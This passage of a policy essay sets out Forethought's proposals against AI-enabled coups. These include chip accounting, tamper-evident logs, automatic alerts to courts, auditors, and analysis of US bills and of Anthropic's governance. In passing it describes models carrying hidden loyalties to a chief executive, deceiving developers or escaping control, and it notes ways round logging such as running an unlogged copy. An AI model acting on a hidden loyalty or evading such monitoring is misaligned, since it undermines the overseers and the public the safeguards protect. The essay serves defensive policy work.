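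Outsiders also need to know who is using the strongest models, for what purpose and with how much computing power. People can lie about a project's purpose more easily than about how many chips it uses. But chip counts are never exact. Suppose a data centre can run a million copies of a model, and its records account for 98% of its capacity. The unexplained 2% could be idle chips and bookkeeping errors, or 20,000 copies working on a plot.

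Access to the full model specification matters because the public version may leave something out, such as an extra instruction that a president's office demanded. Forethought proposes that companies show the full text to several parties, publish a redacted version and have independent auditors check that the redactions are justified. Companies would also publish how well their models follow the specification.

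Some of this information could help criminals or foreign rivals. Forethought proposes sharing the sensitive parts with many of the company's employees, government officials, expert bodies and legislators from every major party. Telling only a committee's chair would be much less useful, because the chair may belong to the president's party.

### Logs, alerts and whistleblowers

Forethought proposes that US agencies log all their use of AI and that the logs count as federal records. Officials can't lawfully destroy federal records without approval from the National Archives. But the log of a surveillance system might stay classified for decades, so somebody with a security clearance would have to read it in time to act on it.

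A log is also useless if the plotter can edit it. One solution is for each entry to include a short code calculated from the previous entry, much like the fingerprint of a model. Changing an old entry then changes every code after it. If the agency sends its latest code to a court and to Congress every hour, it can't change earlier entries without their noticing. This doesn't catch someone who runs a copy of the model on an unlogged machine, which is another reason to count chips.

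Nobody could read all these logs, so Forethought suggests that software flag suspicious activity and alert a congressional committee or a court like the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Congress created that court in 1978, after a Senate investigation exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies. The chief justice chooses its eleven judges, so a president can't replace them. But the judges usually hear only the government's side and have approved nearly all surveillance requests. Automatic alerts would give them information that the agency had not chosen to present.

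The alerts, like an army AI's refusals, should be limited to a few serious kinds of event, such as an order to investigate a member of Congress. If the software checked all of an agency's million daily tasks and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, the court would get 100 false alarms a day.

Whistleblowers can explain things that logs don't record, such as why a superior wanted something done. But American law often routes their complaints through officials who answer to the person accused. In August 2019 a CIA officer filed a complaint about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies found it credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence consulted the White House and the Justice Department and did not pass it to Congress. The inspector general then told the intelligence committees that a complaint existed.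 Within weeks the committees had received the complaint and the House had opened an impeachment inquiry. Trump dismissed the inspector general in April 2020.

Forethought wants national security whistleblowers to be able to report directly to Congress. As AI replaces staff, though, there will be fewer people to blow the whistle, so Forethought also suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. A plotter who controlled the system could turn off these alerts, so someone else should run the software that sends them.

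### Auditors, and legislators who can understand them

Forethought would give auditors the model's internals, training data and code, along with the history of changes to that code. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* points out that the few independent groups that test models today, such as METR and Apollo Research, depend on whatever access they can negotiate. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, wants the law to require independent monitors inside every company that holds these systems.

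People disagree about who should employ the auditors. The opinion piece favours licensed private firms, because no existing test can show that a model is safe and a new industry might invent one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) replies that government testing could be faster and more independent because there are only about five leading companies, but that it would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools.

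Government testers are more independent of the companies but less independent of the president. Having both kinds of tester, and a third that works for Congress, would be safer against a coup. Forethought wants to strengthen the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its head serves a fifteen-year term, and only Congress can start their removal.

Legislators also need help to understand what auditors tell them. In 2003 the White House briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller on a secret programme of warrantless surveillance. The briefing formally informed Congress, but Rockefeller wrote to Vice-President Dick Cheney that he couldn't evaluate the programme, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and the secrecy rules kept him from consulting his staff.

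Congress used to get technical advice from its own Office of Technology Assessment, which both parties governed jointly. The office cost about $22 million a year, and Congress closed it in 1995 to save money. Forethought suggests bringing it back, placing more engineers in congressional offices and giving legislators and judges AI tools of their own. Those tools should come from a different supplier than the executive's, because a hidden loyalty in a shared supplier's AI could corrupt both sets of tools.

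### Who can remove whom at Anthropic

The most direct protection against a chief executive who wants to seize power is someone who can dismiss them. Arranging this can be complicated. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to go public with a structure that, according to Fortune, gives public shareholders almost no control.

| Who | What they control | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust | They elect a majority of the board | An amendment to the trust's powers |
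| The board | It can dismiss the chief executive | The trust can elect different directors |
| The seven co-founders, through a company they own | One share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else | Fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days |
| Public shareholders | The remaining votes | They can sell their shares |

Amodei is one of the seven co-founders. If the founders' share gives them no say in choosing the trust's directors, it couldn't stop those directors from dismissing him. The trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, so they have less reason than ordinary investors to overlook a profitable abuse of power.

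The trust's power has no end date, but the trust can be amended, so this protection depends on who can amend it. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If a similar rule still applied, with a threshold of 75%, and the founders' 50.1% counted towards it, they would need only half of the other votes. If amendments also needed the trustees' agreement, the founders would have to persuade the trustees to accept less power.

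The 90-day rule stops one or two founders from keeping control for years after the others have left. It is less useful in an emergency, because a coup with advanced AI might be over in less than 90 days. Founder control does have the advantage of preventing a president's rich allies from buying enough shares to take over Anthropic, as they could at an ordinary public company.

A board with a clear right to dismiss the chief executive may still be unable to control who runs the company. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

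The employees won because OpenAI couldn't operate without them. At a company that had replaced its staff with AI, the outcome would depend on whether the AI systems followed the board or the chief executive it had just dismissed. The board would have to settle this in advance and make sure a dismissed chief executive lost access at once. Forethought also wants employees to keep some influence over AI development even after AI could replace them, with different human teams in charge of different stages. Companies may not want to pay people they no longer need, so this would probably require a law.

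### A single national project

Some American politicians are willing to consider merging the leading AI companies into a single national project. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal leaves open even nationalisation as a way to prevent or manage superintelligence.

The best argument for a single project, besides better security, is that competing companies skimp on safety. Forethought accepts that one project could reduce racing and invest more in safety. But ending the race between American companies wouldn't end the race with China, and China might speed up if it saw the project as a weapons programme.

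The main argument against centralisation is that it creates a single point of failure. If the army and every ministry used AI from one project, one hidden loyalty or software flaw would affect them all. Today an army could use one company's AI to monitor another's, but that works only while both are about equally capable. A project without competitors would also have less reason to share its best models.

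Whether centralisation is worth it depends on how much it changes the risks of a catastrophic accident and a coup. As an invented example, suppose competing companies create a 10% risk of an accident and a 2% risk of a coup. A single project might cut the accident risk to 6% but raise the coup risk to 7%, for a total of 13% instead of 12%. If safeguards kept the coup risk at 4%, the total would be only 10%. People who agree about the dangers of racing can therefore still disagree about a national project.

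The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a poor model for such safeguards. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman's committee on war spending began asking about a secret plant in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked Truman to leave it alone, and Truman did. He got a full briefing on the bomb only in April 1945, nearly two weeks after becoming president.

Congress oversaw atomic energy more closely after the Second World War. A 1946 law put it under a new civilian commission, which had to keep a joint congressional committee "fully and currently informed". The Federation of American Scientists, founded by some of the scientists who had built the bomb, supported the law. Forethought suggests that AI researchers organise in a similar way now, while their employers still need them.

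Forethought would prefer a national AI project to be a partnership with private companies rather than an outright nationalisation, with several organisations selling access to the models. Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments would oversee the project, and no single official could make too many decisions alone. Its rules would forbid using the AI for the political gain of any person or party. Forethought's later policy proposals add mandatory outside audits and a sunset clause that would end the project's powers unless Congress renewed them.

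The sunset clause may be the most valuable of these because the president would need a majority in both chambers to renew the project. Without the clause, Congress would have to pass a law to abolish the project, and the president could veto it with only 34 loyal senators to uphold the veto. Forethought wants someone to draft such a plan now, because a government that sets up a project during a crisis will probably use whatever plan already exists.

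### The bills before Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI (the most capable models) in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. A fourth bill, Schiff's HALO Act, concerns the Pentagon's own use of AI. The table shows how far each bill would limit someone who wanted to seize power.

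| Bill | Main rule | Would it limit a company leader? | Would it limit a president? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private firms assess the largest developers | Somewhat, by giving outsiders access | Hardly |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before they release a model | Somewhat, but mainly at release | No, and it could add to the president's power |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside the companies and test models before anyone uses them | Yes, more than the others | Hardly, and it could add to the president's power |
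| HALO Act | Legal limits on autonomous strikes and domestic surveillance | No | Yes, within the Pentagon |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is strict about accidents involving AI models but might not cover a model used in a coup. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, so some details may have changed. The July text defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the things the bill lists: help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight; or escape control. A model that designed an army of drones for its company's chief executive might do none of these, because drones aren't on the list and the chief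 executive would be overseeing the work.

Developers would also have to report a model that deceived them in dangerous ways. But if the chief executive had planted a hidden loyalty in the model, it would be deceiving everyone except the person in charge.

The disclosures required by the July text could still expose a plot by accident. The largest developers would have to give the licensed firms unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the assessments would cover models used only inside the company. Developers would also send the regulator a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The penalty for breaking the reporting rules is up to $1 million per violation per day, but that wouldn't deter someone who expected to control the Justice Department within a year.

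This text does much less to restrain a president. It excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the president's own lawyers would be the first to decide what was lawful. The Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss at any time, appoints the regulator. States may sue companies, but while a federal case is under way they can't sue over the same violations, and any case they have already begun stops. A president allied with a company could therefore block the states by having the Attorney General bring a weak case and let it drag on.

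The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would do the most to constrain a company leader. Hashim and colleagues say it would let CAISI require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. That would keep human witnesses where a secret loyalty is most likely to begin. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Jacobs's office, the bill would also include emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months.

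The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would both give the Commerce Department strong powers over companies, and a president could misuse those powers. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could delay approval for a company that had refused the Pentagon's terms. Presidents already have some of this power, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June. A licensing law could improve on the current arrangement, which is largely secret, if it set clear criteria and let companies appeal to a court.

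The HALO Act is the only one of the four aimed at the executive. *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026), from Sen. Schiff's office, says the act would require a clear chain of command for lethal strikes that use AI. It would also forbid the Pentagon to remove humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons, protect staff who report misuse, and let them stay anonymous. The bans extend to the Pentagon's support for other agencies, but they might not apply to a police force or border agency that bought its own AI.

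None of the three frontier bills would override stronger state laws. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three state laws protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents (IAPP, *A View from DC*). A president can't repeal these laws, but states have little power to regulate what the federal government does with AI, so the laws mainly protect against company leaders.

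Companies are also trying to shape the federal rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

### Could a leader remove the safeguards first?

The obvious objection to all these proposals is that someone planning a coup would start by removing the safeguards. How easily they could do that depends on whose agreement they would need.

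| Safeguard | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|
| The White House's demand that AI developers hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 | The president |
| The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons | The Pentagon's leaders |
| A company's model specification | The company's leaders |
| Limits in a contract between a company and an agency | Both sides together, though the agency can look for another supplier |
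| A federal law | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber |
| A state's AI law | The state, or Congress by overriding it |

Leaders can also ignore a rule without repealing it. A system that automatically sends its logs to a court is therefore a stronger safeguard than a law requiring officials to send them, because someone would have to disable the system to stop the logs from reaching the court.

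Forethought argues that the first three safeguards in the table help even though the person they restrain can cancel them, because many people who would take power if it were easy would never work hard for it. Suppose ten leaders would each seize power if it took one afternoon, but only two of them would spend a year dismantling safeguards first. The safeguards would then prevent eight of the ten attempts, even if they never stopped a determined plotter. Safeguards that impose little burden would also last longer, because a leader would find it harder to claim that they slowed down important work.

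Removing a safeguard can also alert everyone else. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The Attorney General resigned rather than carry out the order, his deputy also refused, and the Justice Department's third-ranking official dismissed Cox. After a public outcry, Nixon had to accept a new special prosecutor, and the House began an impeachment inquiry. Nixon resigned the following August.

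Such warnings don't always lead to action. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. A judge later ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors. Unlike in 1973, the president's own party controlled Congress at the time. Democrats will take over both chambers in January 2027, so for the two years after that, a warning about the president is more likely to reach committees that want to act on it.

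Leaders might support these safeguards if they can't be sure who will hold power next. Forethought borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of a "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing what position they will have. Neither party knows who will win the presidency in 2028, but the sitting president already holds the office and could veto limits on it. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in the middle of 2027, most of it would take effect around January 2029, when the next president takes office. The delay might make the limits easier for the current president to accept, but most of them wouldn't apply during his term.
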